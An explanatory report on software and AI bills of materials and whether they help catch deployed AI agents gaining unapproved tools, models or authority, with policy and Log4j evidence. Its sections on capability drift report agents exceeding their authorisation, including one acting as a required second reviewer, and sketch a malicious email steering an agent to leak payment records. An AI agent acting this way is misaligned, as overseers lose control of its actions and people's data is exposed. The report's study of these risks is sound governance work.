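# Do component inventories reduce the risk that deployed AI agents gain unapproved capabilities?

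## Software component lists, AI agents and how agents change after approval

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, their versions and how they depend on one another. Most programs contain a good deal of code from elsewhere, and those outside components contain others in turn. When someone finds a security flaw in a widely used component, organisations can search their lists to see whether they run it. Governments and companies are now extending the idea to AI agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it takes actions as well as producing text. It can acquire new tools, new data and even a new underlying model after an organisation has approved it.

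People arguing about the value of software bills of materials (SBOMs) often merge three claims: that a list exists, that it is accurate and used, and that using it lowers risk. Evidence for one is only weak support for the others. A company can keep a complete list of the components in every program it runs and never consult it. The same is true of the newer lists that cover AI. SBOMs and these AI lists are together called component inventories.

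### What an SBOM records

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the current baseline, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026 with 17 partner agencies. It sets out 17 data fields, up from seven in 2021 by the count in TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. It creates no new legal duty. Nine fields describe the list itself, including who made it, when, with which software and at what stage of development. The other eight describe each component.

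Five kinds of component data do most of the work:

- The **producer** is the organisation that made the component. The 2021 version called this field "supplier", a word that left the position of distributors unclear.
- The **name** is whatever the producer calls the component.
- The **version** picks out one particular release.
- The **identifier** is a standard code that works as a look-up key in databases. People can see that two spellings refer to the same library, while a database query may miss one of them. The common schemes are Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) and Package-URL (PURL).
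- The **dependency relation** records that one component needs another in order to work.

The remaining fields hold the licence and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint.

CISA wants a software bill of materials (SBOM) to list components at every level, including the components of components, so that a recipient who hears of a new flaw should be able to conclude that it does not affect them if the flawed component is not listed. A single omission can make that conclusion false. CISA also asks for a new SBOM with every release, and asks its author to mark missing information as either unknown or withheld.

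The two main formats for software component lists are SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), an ISO standard, and CycloneDX, a standard of the industry body Ecma. Programs and people can read both, and CISA advises organisations to accept either.

Developers rarely write these lists by hand. Instead, they run a generator over the files in a software project. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2026) distinguishes the project file, in which developers name the components they want directly, from the lock file, which a package manager writes when it installs the project's components. A project file may allow any version between 1.2.1 and 1.5.3 and leave out indirect components. The lock file gives the exact version of every component, direct or indirect, which makes it a much better starting point for an SBOM.

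### From a list to a lower risk

An SBOM lists components but not their flaws. To find those, a vulnerability scanner looks up each entry in databases of publicly known vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. These usually have a CVE number, from the catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each database record gives the range of affected versions, which the scanner compares with the version in the SBOM. For example, if an accounting program contains version 2.3.1 of a library for reading PDF files and a new record covers versions 2.0.0 to 2.3.4, the scanner raises an alert.

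The usual scanner makes only that comparison. It does not check whether the accounting program ever runs the faulty part of the library, so a correct match can still be irrelevant, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Many developers put the scanner into the automated process that builds and releases their software, where it can serve as a gate, a check that blocks a change until someone approves or repairs it.

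For the list to make the accounting program safer, five things have to happen in order:

1. **Listing.** The SBOM contains the PDF library, with the right version.
2. **Matching.** Someone has published the flaw, and the scanner connects the record to the entry.
3. **Judging relevance.** A person or a program works out whether the flaw matters in this product.
4. **Fixing.** The supplier or the user installs a repaired version, removes the library or shuts off the faulty part.
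5. **Confirming.** Someone checks that the repaired version is the one now running everywhere.

The chain works only if all five links hold. If each one holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A single weak link also limits the benefit of the whole chain. An organisation that repairs only a fifth of the relevant flaws it finds gets at most a fifth of the possible benefit, however good its lists are. This is why a high-quality SBOM can easily have little effect on security, though the numbers here are only illustrative.

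Even a chain that works every time does not show how much the list contributed, because the organisation might have learned of the flaw from the supplier's notice or an automatic update. The list reduces risk only to the extent that the organisation removes flaws more often or sooner than it would have without it. According to CISA's guidance, an SBOM alone is data, and its benefit depends on the analysis and decisions that follow.

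### What an agent is made of

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system, built on a language model, that perceives its environment, tracks its state across turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or other agents. The model produces the text and makes the decisions. The software around it, called the harness, gives it prompts, tools and memory and lets it make repeated attempts.

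A hypothetical company sets up an agent to handle supplier invoices and approves it with one model, a mail reader and a payments database. The agent reads incoming mail, picks out the invoices, checks each against the database and prepares a payment, which a clerk releases. Its components include the model, the harness and the two tools. Its authority is what the company permits it to do. It may read the mailbox and query and update the database, but it may not pay anyone unless the clerk releases the payment.

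A tool is any function or outside service that the agent can call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a call works. The model receives definitions of the available tools and writes a structured request, the host program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, where it may influence the next step. Because results feed back into the model, any account of an agent's parts should include its data sources. The mailbox holds the invoices that the agent needs and anything strangers send, including text meant to redirect the agent.

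Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic released as open source in November 2024. In July 2026, the project behind the standard reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project describes an architecture with three roles. The host is the application in which the agent runs, and it enforces security rules and handles consent. The host contains clients, each of which connects to one server. Servers provide the tools, and a server can be a small program on the same computer or a service that another company runs.

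A client asks a server for a list of its tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the protocol's specification, each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. A tool definition has no version field of its own, so it lacks the data that SBOM scanners depend on most. If the list changes, a server that supports change notices should send one, but only to clients that have subscribed. The standard notice states only that the list has changed, so the client has to fetch the list again to see how. The specification recommends that a human be able to refuse any individual tool call, but it does not require anyone to approve the new list.

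Agents also increasingly use tools that alter something in the world. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which these "action" tools rose from 27% to 65% of use. An out-of-date inventory is more worrying when the tools can send, delete or pay for things than when they only search.

### Three kinds of inventory

An ordinary SBOM still applies to the invoice agent, because the agent is software. Two other kinds of inventory list the parts an SBOM leaves out.

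| Inventory | What it records | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | Software components, their versions, identifiers and dependencies | The code libraries in the harness, the mail reader and the database connection |
| AI-BOM | The software list plus models, datasets and training details | The model's name, version and producer, and what the producer discloses about its training |
| Agent BOM | The agent's model, prompts, tools, memory, data sources and permissions | The instructions for checking invoices, access to the mailbox and database, and the rule that a clerk releases payments |

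The nearest thing to an official AI-BOM comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which calls it an "SBOM for AI". Its recommended entries are all voluntary and include a hash of the model's files, the origin of each dataset and the flow of data between parts of the system. Tools have no entry of their own, but they appear among the examples for two others, "system components" and "infrastructure software". The group also considered an entry for how much a system decides on its own, and recognised that this mattered for security, but did not make it a separate entry.

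Agent BOMs are at an earlier stage. Chu has published a schema for one, and *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes another that centres on authority.

People use these names loosely. In SC Media UK's *What Is An AI Bill Of Materials?*, Mike Anderson of the security company Netskope says an AI-BOM covers where a system's intelligence came from and "what it's allowed to do", which includes much of the table's last row. A buyer who asks a supplier for an AI-BOM may therefore receive a description of a model's training or of an agent's powers, and only the second would mention the clerk.

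### Capability drift

Capability drift is a change, after approval, in what a deployed agent can do. Suppose that six months later, the invoice agent has a web tool that an engineer added so it could look up suppliers' addresses. The company that hosts the model has replaced it with a newer one under the same name without telling anyone. The agent also now shares a memory with an agent that answers customer complaints. The original approval file still lists one model, a mail reader and a payments database.

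All three are changes in components, and in principle a fresh inventory would show them. The web tool and the shared memory would appear as new entries. The model switch is harder to detect because the name stays the same, and a customer who reaches the model over the internet doesn't have its files to compute a hash. Under the G7 guidance, the writer of the list should enter "unknown" in that case, which is accurate but leaves the model's line in the inventory identical before and after the switch.

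A **change in authority** can happen with every component in place. For example, an administrator might give the invoice agent the right to release payments under 500 euros without the clerk. An update to a tool can also change the agent's authority. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examines whether a change to a tool's schema widens the authority that someone delegated to the agent. Suppose the payments tool accepts an invoice number and an amount, and an update adds an optional field for a different bank account. The tool's name stays the same, and the update passes a compatibility check because every old request still works. But keeping the agent's authority within its old limits requires that the tool accept no new kinds of request, and it now accepts requests to pay a different account. *SchemaCaps* notes that web browsers already deal with a simpler form of this problem by disabling an extension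 when an update adds a permission.

An agent's authority can also grow without anyone editing a setting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes "overextension", in which a permission that a user gave for one purpose stays in force and the agent uses it for other activities. In one case, an agent acted with an engineer's standing in a review process, and its action counted as that of the second person whom the rules required. An inventory of permissions would have looked correct throughout. The agent had exceeded the purpose of the permission, which few inventories record.

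Lastly, an agent's **behaviour can change** while its components and authority stay the same. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable procedures known as agent skills, points out that a change in an outside service or data format can undermine a skill's assumptions and produce unintended behaviour, even though nobody has touched the skill. For example, the invoice agent might start to misread amounts because a large supplier has redesigned its invoices. Strictly speaking, the agent can do no more than before, but whoever approved it relied on its behaviour in tests as well as its permissions, and it no longer behaves as it did in those tests.

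Some unwanted behaviour that looks like drift was probably present from the start. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceeded their authorisation during tasks with many tool calls, repeating each task four times. Among tasks in which an agent exceeded its authorisation at least once, it did so in about 83 to 86% of runs on average. One model, Llama-4-Maverick, was less consistent, but it also seldom finished its tasks. The overall consistency is hard to attribute to chance. It suggests a stable tendency that a good test before approval could have caught but that would not appear in a record of later changes, because nothing had changed.

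The categories overlap. The web tool is a new component that also gives the agent new authority, because the agent can now send requests to outside addresses. The new model does not change the agent's permissions but may behave quite differently within them. Through the shared memory, text that a customer wrote to the complaints agent can reach the agent that prepares payments.

### No public database of dangerous capabilities

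The older model fits part of the invoice agent well. If the web tool's code contains a published vulnerability, a scanner can match it as it would for any other library, and all five links of the chain apply. The difficulty is the web access that even a flawless tool provides. The scanner could flag the PDF library in the accounting program because someone had already found the flaw, given it a number and published the affected versions. There is no comparable public database in which the company could look up "web access" and learn that it is dangerous.

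It is hard to see how one could work in the same way. A flaw in version 2.3.1 of a library is present in every copy, even if some users never run the faulty code. The danger of a web tool depends on what it is combined with, which is particular to each company's agent. The tool is harmless in an agent that summarises the news, but if an agent reads mail from strangers and can see payment records, a malicious email could make it use the tool to send those records out.

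A company can write its own rules, such as one barring any agent with access to payments from the open web, and have software check each new inventory against them. It can also have software flag every expansion of authority, as *SchemaCaps* proposes, and let a person decide whether it is acceptable. Either way, the matching step depends on local judgement, which the company has to supply before any list can trigger an alert. The fixing step also differs, because a repaired library normally does everything the old one did, whereas the remedy for a dangerous web tool may be to remove it, even though an engineer added it for a reason.

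## Three views of what an inventory is worth

Advocates of component inventories argue that an inventory must come before any other defence, because people cannot repair or govern software they do not know they run. Sceptics reply that inventories turn into paperwork, and that the effort should go into secure development and limiting what software can do. A newer view, specific to agents, is that an inventory helps only if it records what an agent is authorised to do and someone compares that record with what the agent does while it runs.

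### Inventory first

Allan Friedman is probably the best-known advocate of SBOMs. He worked on them in the US government for about a decade, left CISA in 2025 and now advises the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In an interview for RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), he said that much of his early work came from indignation that companies were selling software to the US government and to critical infrastructure without being able to tell their customers what was in it. He said he is still shocked that people find it odd to ask. Spice Labs, a software supply-chain company that Friedman advises, sponsored the interview.

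The practical argument for inventories is that a seller who cannot name a program's components cannot check whether a new flaw affects it, and the buyer is even less able to. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) extends this argument to AI and gives operational, economic and strategic reasons for wanting an inventory.

The operational reason to keep an inventory is to find affected systems quickly, as with other software, but with AI the problem may be in a model or a dataset. Suppose the producer of the invoice agent's model announces that someone tampered with its training data. A company with an AI-BOM for each of its agents can search for the model's name instead of having to ask every team and supplier.

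The economic reason for inventories is that they could change what suppliers do before anything goes wrong. Buyers usually cannot tell when a product contains badly sourced data or neglected code, so they cannot pay less for it. If an inventory showed them these flaws, suppliers would have a reason to choose better components. In principle, this would benefit even buyers who never read the inventory, as long as suppliers expect that somebody will. The strategic reason is more political. Asking for AI-BOMs makes it clear that the models and data behind critical systems need the same care as code.

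There is no agreement yet on what an AI-BOM must contain, so Friedman and Leiserson suggest that policymakers could start with a duty that needs no standard list. A producer would have to know what is in its products, answer questions about possible risks and be clear about what it does not know. They point to the payment card industry's security standard, which requires companies to keep an inventory of custom software and its third-party components but does not prescribe a format. Customers could then ask specific questions. A European company might want to know whether anyone collected a system's training data outside a data protection regime, and it might accept a certificate instead of the full list of sources. Customers would not see the underlying records, so they would have to rely on the producer's word, backed by contract law and the law on false claims.

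CISA calls SBOMs a necessary step towards informed decisions about risk, and treats untracked software as a threat in its own right. It also argues that an organisation that can search its SBOMs for a newly vulnerable component responds significantly faster than one without SBOMs. This is the most testable claim on this side of the debate, but CISA gives no figure for the difference.

### What governments ask for

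US policy on SBOMs dates from Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, according to a law firm's briefing, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, then directed federal agencies to collect signed statements from suppliers about their security practices and, where appropriate, SBOMs. In January 2026, the office's director, Russell Vought, withdrew those instructions. This mainly ended the rule that every agency must obtain a supplier's statement on a standard form before using certain outside software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The executive order remains in effect. Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) lets agencies keep using the form and write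 contracts that entitle them to a current SBOM.

The European Union, by contrast, is making SBOMs mandatory for "products with digital elements" under its Cyber Resilience Act. *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) sets out the timetable. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The main duties, including the SBOM, apply from 11 December 2027. The OpenChain Project, a Linux Foundation project that has drafted a compliance checklist, gives its members the same date.

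| Rule or guidance | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US law on medical devices | Binding since March 2023 | Makers of "cyber devices" submit an SBOM before they can sell them |
| US rule on connected vehicles | Binding since March 2025 | Importers and manufacturers keep proof that they checked their supply chain, which may take the form of an SBOM |
| US budget office memorandum M-26-05 | In effect since January 2026 | Agencies keep a complete inventory of software and hardware, and may ask suppliers for SBOMs |
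| EU Cyber Resilience Act | SBOM duty from December 2027 | Manufacturers draw up a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least the top-level components |
| CISA's minimum elements | Voluntary, July 2026 | Producers list components at every level and issue a new SBOM with each release |
| G7 guidance on AI | Voluntary, May 2026 | Developers and deployers add models, datasets, infrastructure and security measures to an ordinary SBOM |

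The medical device law is the strictest in practice, because the US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to accept an application with a deficient SBOM. The EU's duty is broader but requires less detail. If the accounting program contains a library for writing reports, and that library contains the faulty PDF library, an SBOM that listed only the report library would meet the Act's minimum. A scanner using that SBOM would raise no alert when someone published the PDF flaw. An SBOM that followed CISA's guidance would list both libraries, but the guidance is voluntary.

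The Act doesn't require manufacturers to publish their SBOMs, but they must give them to market surveillance authorities that make a reasoned request. Trent reports an argument that manufacturers need good SBOMs anyway, because they must report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours and can hardly do so without knowing which products contain it.

The EU has no equivalent duty to produce an AI-BOM, but its AI Act requires technical documentation covering a system's architecture, software components and training data. Morgan Lewis expects the G7 guidance to help companies prepare that documentation. The firm also expects the guidance to gain force indirectly, through contracts, purchasing rules and insurers' questionnaires.

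Friedman and Leiserson are less impressed with the G7's work. The G7's cybersecurity agencies set out the concept in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and published 50 recommended entries eleven months later. Friedman and Leiserson object that an optional list cannot serve as a minimum, and that entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for two organisations to fill in the same way. They also think the G7 skipped the step that made SBOMs succeed, an open process in which software companies, security researchers and open-source developers agreed on the contents. The G7 group expects to revise the list. The strongest supporters of AI-BOMs therefore do not yet agree on what one should contain.

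### Paperwork in place of security

Dan Lorenc is co-founder and chief executive of Chainguard, which sells vetted packages of open-source software, so he too has a commercial interest. In Runtime's *Why SBOMs went over like a bomb*, he said he had not seen anybody "really get value" out of SBOMs and called them mostly a "regulatory check box". The main purpose of SBOMs is to help organisations manage vulnerabilities, and he argues that existing scanners already do this by examining the software directly, without the extra step of an SBOM.

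This argument is good for a company that has the source code, but weaker for one that buys closed software and has to rely on what the supplier discloses, the situation that made Friedman indignant. Some scanners can examine finished programs without the source code, but a buyer would still have to run one on every product and every update.

Lorenc (2026), in *Why SBOMs aren't a silver bullet*, raises a different objection, that an SBOM describes what ends up in a piece of software but not how it got there. The attack on XZ Utils, a widely used open-source component, illustrates the problem. Friedman and Leiserson note that investigators traced it to a single contributor, who is still anonymous. An SBOM created before the attack was discovered could have listed the component's correct name and version without revealing anything wrong, though the same SBOM would have helped people find the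 affected copies afterward. Lorenc's objection therefore applies much more to preventing such attacks than to cleaning up after them.

Sceptics also worry that if inventories become compulsory, suppliers will do only enough to comply. *The SBOM Evolution*, an assessment by the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, reports that some programs that generate SBOMs frequently fill gaps with "no assertion". A list full of these entries may meet a government's minimum requirements while being about as useful as no data. Better entries take manual work, so a supplier that only wants to comply has little reason to provide them.

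Vought's criticism of the old federal rules is similar. He described them as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also objected that the rules kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs and ignored the threat from insecure hardware. His criticism does not mention SBOMs, though people sometimes read the memorandum as a rejection of them. He was criticizing the earlier rules as a whole, which relied more on suppliers' signed statements than on SBOMs. The same criticism may apply to the duty Friedman and Leiserson propose for AI producers, which would also rely on suppliers' statements.

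Industry opposition predates this memorandum: in 2023, trade associations objected to the federal government's possible collection of SBOMs. DFRLab's *Why Do SBOM Haters Hate?* (2023), a reply from a research group at the Atlantic Council, found the objection strange, partly because many of the associations' members were already investing in the technology. It conceded that nobody had settled how organisations would produce and use SBOMs.

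Sceptics now have a new argument based on AI. LeMagIT's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that speakers at the Open Source Summit in Prague in October 2026 argued that the law's SBOM controls were already obsolete because developers use generative AI so heavily. The SBOM duty takes effect more than a year after the summit.

Trent explains how such a failure could happen. A coding agent may take a faulty function from an old library, reword it and paste it into a program. Neither the project file nor the lock file lists the library, so the SBOM omits it, even though the program now has the flaw. An agent may also invent a plausible name for a library that does not exist. Attackers register these names and publish malicious libraries under them. Such a library may appear in the SBOM, but only after the developer has installed it. Trent still wants SBOMs, and recommends that companies generate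 them from the finished program as well as from its source files. He acknowledges that this would not catch the reworded function.

As an alternative, Vought directs agencies to the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices from the US standards institute NIST, among other resources. Lorenc's company tries to control what developers download. The same reasoning can apply to limits on running software. For example, the company with the invoice agent could block the agent's computer from reaching the open web, except for the few addresses it needs. A newly added web tool could then do much less harm, even if nobody had listed it.

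### Authority on the record

The third view is based on a weakness that both other positions have when the software is an agent. A complete component list can show that the invoice agent has a web tool, but it may not show that an administrator has let the agent release small payments without the clerk. A network block would not stop those payments, because the agent is supposed to have access to the payments database.

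This view has fewer prominent advocates than the other two, and its support is scattered. Dutta and Moharir's *AgentRiskBOM* centres the inventory on authority. *SchemaCaps* proposes that software flag any tool update that expands what an agent may do. Neither is an official standard, and official guidance does not yet go this far.

The G7 group came closest with an entry on autonomy that it considered but left out. The entry could have helped people judge how much damage a compromised system might do, but the group noted that countries may handle the matter differently, including through safety requirements. Morgan Lewis singled out the omission as worth watching as companies deploy more agents. A careful author could describe the clerk's role under "security controls" in the current G7 list, where the examples include access controls. But no item specifically covers that role, so two versions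 of the invoice agent, one that needs the clerk and one that does not, could have identical inventories.

Besides recording an agent's authority, the proposal requires someone to compare the record with the agent in operation. Two comparisons are possible.

The first comparison is between the components on the list and the components that are running. People who aren't thinking about agents already want this. In Eclipse Foundation's *Generating an SBOM is not enough for Java teams*, the software developer Ixchel Ruiz argues that generating an SBOM is much easier than proving it correct, and the article describes the harder task as showing that the SBOM matches what runs in production. According to a footnote in Vought's memorandum, an agency that wants SBOMs from a cloud supplier should ask for one that describes the live system. Comparing the list with the running system would reveal the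 invoice agent's new web tool.

The second comparison is between what an agent is permitted to do and what it does. It would reveal an agent that uses a permission for something other than its original purpose, even if every component matched the list. This comparison is much harder, because somebody has to write down the purpose of each permission in a form that a person or program can check against the agent's actions. Several research groups have proposed ways to govern agents while they run.

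Friedman and Leiserson's answer to the third view is mostly about timing. They agree that agents may start up for a single task, act with delegated authority and disappear when the task is done, and they welcome work on monitoring them. But they consider monitoring methods too immature to require for every kind of AI system, while they think a basic list of models, datasets and software is feasible now. Someone who holds the third view could reply that such a list might give a company false confidence about its agents. Whether it does depends on how the company uses the list.

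### What each side concedes

Hardly anyone in the first camp claims that a list is enough. Friedman says the companies that once sold tools just for SBOMs have all changed direction because they realised that "the point is not to have the SBOM, it's to use the SBOM". *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) introduces a later podcast with him about why knowing what is inside software is only the beginning. The G7 group likewise considers an SBOM for AI insufficient by itself and wants organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. On agents, Friedman and Leiserson concede that an AI-BOM cannot fully capture a system's state or behaviour at a given moment.

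The sceptics make concessions too. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to continue maintaining a complete inventory of their software and hardware. In an older article, *Can SBOMs Save the Software Supply Chain?*, Lorenc wrote that SBOMs could be truly useful if they were of high quality and organisations concentrated on software in production. His later comments are more negative, but they describe the results he has seen and do not rule out better ones.

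After these concessions, the disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. "You need to know what you run" can mean knowing that the company uses a certain accounting program, or knowing that the program contains version 2.3.1 of a PDF library. Vought requires an inventory of software but leaves supplier SBOMs optional, so an agency could comply with a list of programs and no record of what they contain. Friedman wants suppliers to be responsible for knowing what is inside their programs. For agents, there is also the question of what the program may do, which neither kind of knowledge answers.

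Vendors on both sides have commercial interests, so their claims need support from people with nothing to sell. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has published a book in favour of software transparency, acknowledges Lorenc's criticism. It also cautions that Sonatype, which reports large benefits from SBOMs, sells a product that relies on them.

### Five questions in dispute

The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts, and evidence could settle at least some of them.

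1. **Speed of response.** Do organisations with lists repair flaws sooner? CISA compares them with organisations that have no SBOMs. Lorenc's argument calls for a harder comparison, with organisations that have no SBOMs but already scan their software. A list could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

2. **Accuracy.** Are the lists complete and correct enough to rely on? CISA leaves measures of accuracy and completeness outside its minimum elements, and suggests that recipients can use other sources, such as tools that analyse finished programs, to find components the list has missed. But a recipient who has to analyse the program to trust the list has already done much of the work that the list was supposed to save.

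3. **Pace of change.** Can a list stay current? CISA concedes that some cloud services change so often that sending a new SBOM each time might overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. It suggests that suppliers could provide snapshots automatically. An agent that exists for only a few minutes raises the problem in a sharper form, because it may have finished its work before anyone reads the snapshot.

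4. **What a list reveals.** Does it contain the information that matters? The third view holds that component lists reveal too little about agents, since they can omit authority. Some suppliers fear that the lists reveal too much. The US Commerce Department at first proposed that carmakers and importers file SBOMs or hardware lists every year, then dropped the requirement after comments about how sensitive the information was. Many of the largest AI developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so Friedman and Leiserson expect gaps in the lists for exactly the models that people use most. They would have authors record each gap openly, in the hope that customers will press for more.

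5. **Whether anyone acts.** Does a new entry or an alert lead someone to change anything? Friedman expects legal duties and better tools to make the lists part of ordinary security work. Vought's criticism reflects the opposite fear, that a uniform duty mainly produces compliance. With an agent, acting on the list can also be more awkward than installing an update. Someone has to notice the web tool, decide whether the agent should keep it, and have enough standing in the company to overrule the engineer who added it.

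## Do organisations with component lists fix vulnerabilities sooner?

Organisations with component lists may fix vulnerabilities sooner, but the evidence is thin. A US government review of the Log4j flaw of December 2021 found no case of anyone using a software component list (SBOM) to track down vulnerable copies. However, one company found that open-source projects with SBOMs fix flaws 264 days sooner. Neither source compared similar organisations with and without lists, so neither can show how much difference a list makes.

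### The Log4j review

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. By 2021, developers had built it into thousands of other packages, often several levels down, so many organisations ran it without knowing. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a serious flaw that let an attacker run code on a machine by getting a program to log a specially written message. News of the flaw leaked on 9 December, and the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the project, released a repaired version the next day.

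The Log4j flaw was an especially good occasion to use an SBOM, because the flaw was widely known, a fix was available, and much of the difficulty was finding the component. For its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and security executives, engaged with nearly 80 organisations and individuals in 90 days. It spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and "none reported having leveraged them to identify vulnerable deployments of Log4j".

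The Board's finding is narrower than some press accounts, which claimed that none of about 80 organisations had used an inventory. The finding concerns only SBOMs and comes from representatives of organisations that used them, and the Board does not give the number of organisations they represented. The figure of 80 covers everyone the Board dealt with during the inquiry, including individuals and foreign governments. Israel's National Cyber Directorate used another kind of inventory, a database of systems and their configurations, along with scanners and data from internet providers. It reported closing the vulnerability fairly quickly, but credited this to having enough of the right people assigned to critical infrastructure.

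Most organisations searched for Log4j directly. They ran scanners, used software that monitors individual computers, and wrote their own scripts or used their suppliers'. Those with security testers had them probe parts of the network by hand. CISA also published a list of products known to contain the vulnerable component, whereas an SBOM lists all the components of one product.

Advocates can reasonably reply that SBOMs were rare and poorly standardised at the time. The executive order that made them US policy was only seven months old. Sonatype's *State of the Software Supply Chain* (2024), an annual report from a company that sells tools for managing open-source components, counted about 68 new SBOMs a day from open-source projects in March 2022, three months after Log4j. The Board itself noted that SBOMs described the same fields differently, lacked component version information, and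 were hard for recipients to process automatically. A list that names Log4j without a version can narrow a search, but someone still has to check whether each copy is a fixed version.

The review is therefore a reasonable test of the SBOMs that existed in 2021, but a weak test of SBOMs in general. The Board similarly called SBOMs promising but limited, and still recommended that developers ship them with their software. It was much more confident about ordinary inventories of an organisation's equipment and applications, which it described as accepted good practice.

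The Board also found that the organisations that responded best knew where they used Log4j. This supports the advocates' basic point that organisations need to know what software they run. But the same organisations also had technical staff, established procedures for assessing risk, and the ability to coordinate a response across the whole organisation. With those strengths, they would probably have done well even with a mediocre inventory, and the review doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

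The Board reports that one federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4j, which is more than 16 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. The Board does not divide those hours between searching, testing and installing, so the share that a good SBOM would have saved could be large or small. Researchers kept finding further flaws in Log4j, and Apache issued three more upgrades by the end of December. A department could reuse the results of its first search each time, but it had to test and install every upgrade.

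Log4j is also limited evidence on whether lists lower risk. Even if researchers knew exactly how much sooner an organisation with an SBOM had fixed the flaw, they could not say how many break-ins the extra speed prevented. The Board learned of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and found that attackers had exploited it less than many experts predicted. It was cautious about this conclusion because many organisations did not record such attacks and nobody collected the reports centrally.

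### Sonatype's 264 days

Sonatype reports in its executive summary that projects using an SBOM to manage their open-source dependencies took 264 fewer days on average to fix vulnerabilities than projects that did not. If the SBOMs caused that difference, it would largely settle the debate.

Sonatype's description of its method gives a different comparison. The company classified several million open-source components and put a component in the SBOM group if its makers had published it with at least one SBOM, whether or not anyone used the SBOM. It chose this group partly because it expected these projects to have better security practices.

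Later in the same report, Sonatype says that projects backed by a recognised foundation, such as Apache or Eclipse, also resolve security issues 264 days faster than projects without that backing. Heavy overlap between the two groups might produce similar figures, but an exact match would still be surprising. Someone may have attached the result about foundations to SBOMs by mistake. The report doesn't explain the match, and until Sonatype does, it would be unwise to rely much on the SBOM figure.

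Even if the figure is right, it measures how quickly the maintainers of an open-source project replace faulty components and release a new version. Maintainers can usually check in minutes whether they depend on a library by looking at their own lock file, so publishing an SBOM could hardly save them 264 days of searching. It might help in other ways, for example if users who read the list pressed the maintainers for a fix, but Sonatype did not test for this. The figure is even weaker evidence of whether SBOMs help the company that buys the accounting program and wants to know whether the PDF library inside it is faulty. A supplier may publish a list that the buyer never uses, and most of the arguments for SBOMs are about the buyer.

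The most likely explanation for the gap is selection bias, which arises when the groups being compared already differed in ways that affect the result. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 projects have paid staff and fix flaws in 100 days, while 800 rely on volunteers and take 400 days. Half of the staffed projects and 20 of the volunteer projects publish an SBOM, which has no effect on how quickly they fix flaws. Projects with SBOMs would still take 150 days on average and the rest about 366, a difference of about 216 days due entirely to staffing.

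In Sonatype's data, components with SBOMs had more known vulnerabilities than others, but their developers fixed them quickly. Popular components showed the same pattern. Researchers had identified 63% more flaws in them, probably because more people were looking, and their developers fixed flaws 32% faster. Projects with paid maintainers fixed flaws up to 45% faster. If popular and well-funded projects are also more likely to publish SBOMs, popularity and money could explain much of the SBOM group's advantage.

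Publishing an SBOM was also unusual, so the maintainers who chose to do it are unlikely to be typical in other respects, which makes selection bias more of a concern. By June 2024, open-source projects were publishing just over 200 SBOMs a day, about three times the rate of early 2022. But over the preceding 12 months, Sonatype counted only 60,813 new SBOMs against nearly seven million newly published components, or less than 1%.

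A developer choosing between two libraries could still reasonably prefer the one with an SBOM, as a hint that its maintainers are careful, but only while publishing is voluntary. Once a law such as the Cyber Resilience Act obliges manufacturers to produce SBOMs, careless manufacturers will have them too, so having one will be little evidence of care.

### How much time a list can save

After someone publishes a flaw, an organisation remains exposed until it has learned of the flaw, located the affected copies, decided what to do and deployed the fix. An SBOM mainly shortens the search for affected copies. By speeding up that search, it can reduce the total exposure time by at most the fraction spent searching.

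The table gives invented figures for two organisations that both need five days to find their copies of a faulty library.

| Stage | Slow organisation | Fast organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the flaw | 1 day | half a day |
| Locate the copies | 5 days | 5 days |
| Decide what to do | 14 days | half a day |
| Deploy the fix | 40 days | 1 day |
| Total | 60 days | 7 days |
| Most that a perfect list can save | 8% | 71% |

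The list saves both organisations five days, but the relative saving is about nine times as large for the fast one. This may explain some of the disagreement between advocates and sceptics. Someone who has worked with a team that can update everything in a day will see searching as the main obstacle, while someone who has watched updates wait weeks for approval will think of an SBOM as one more document.

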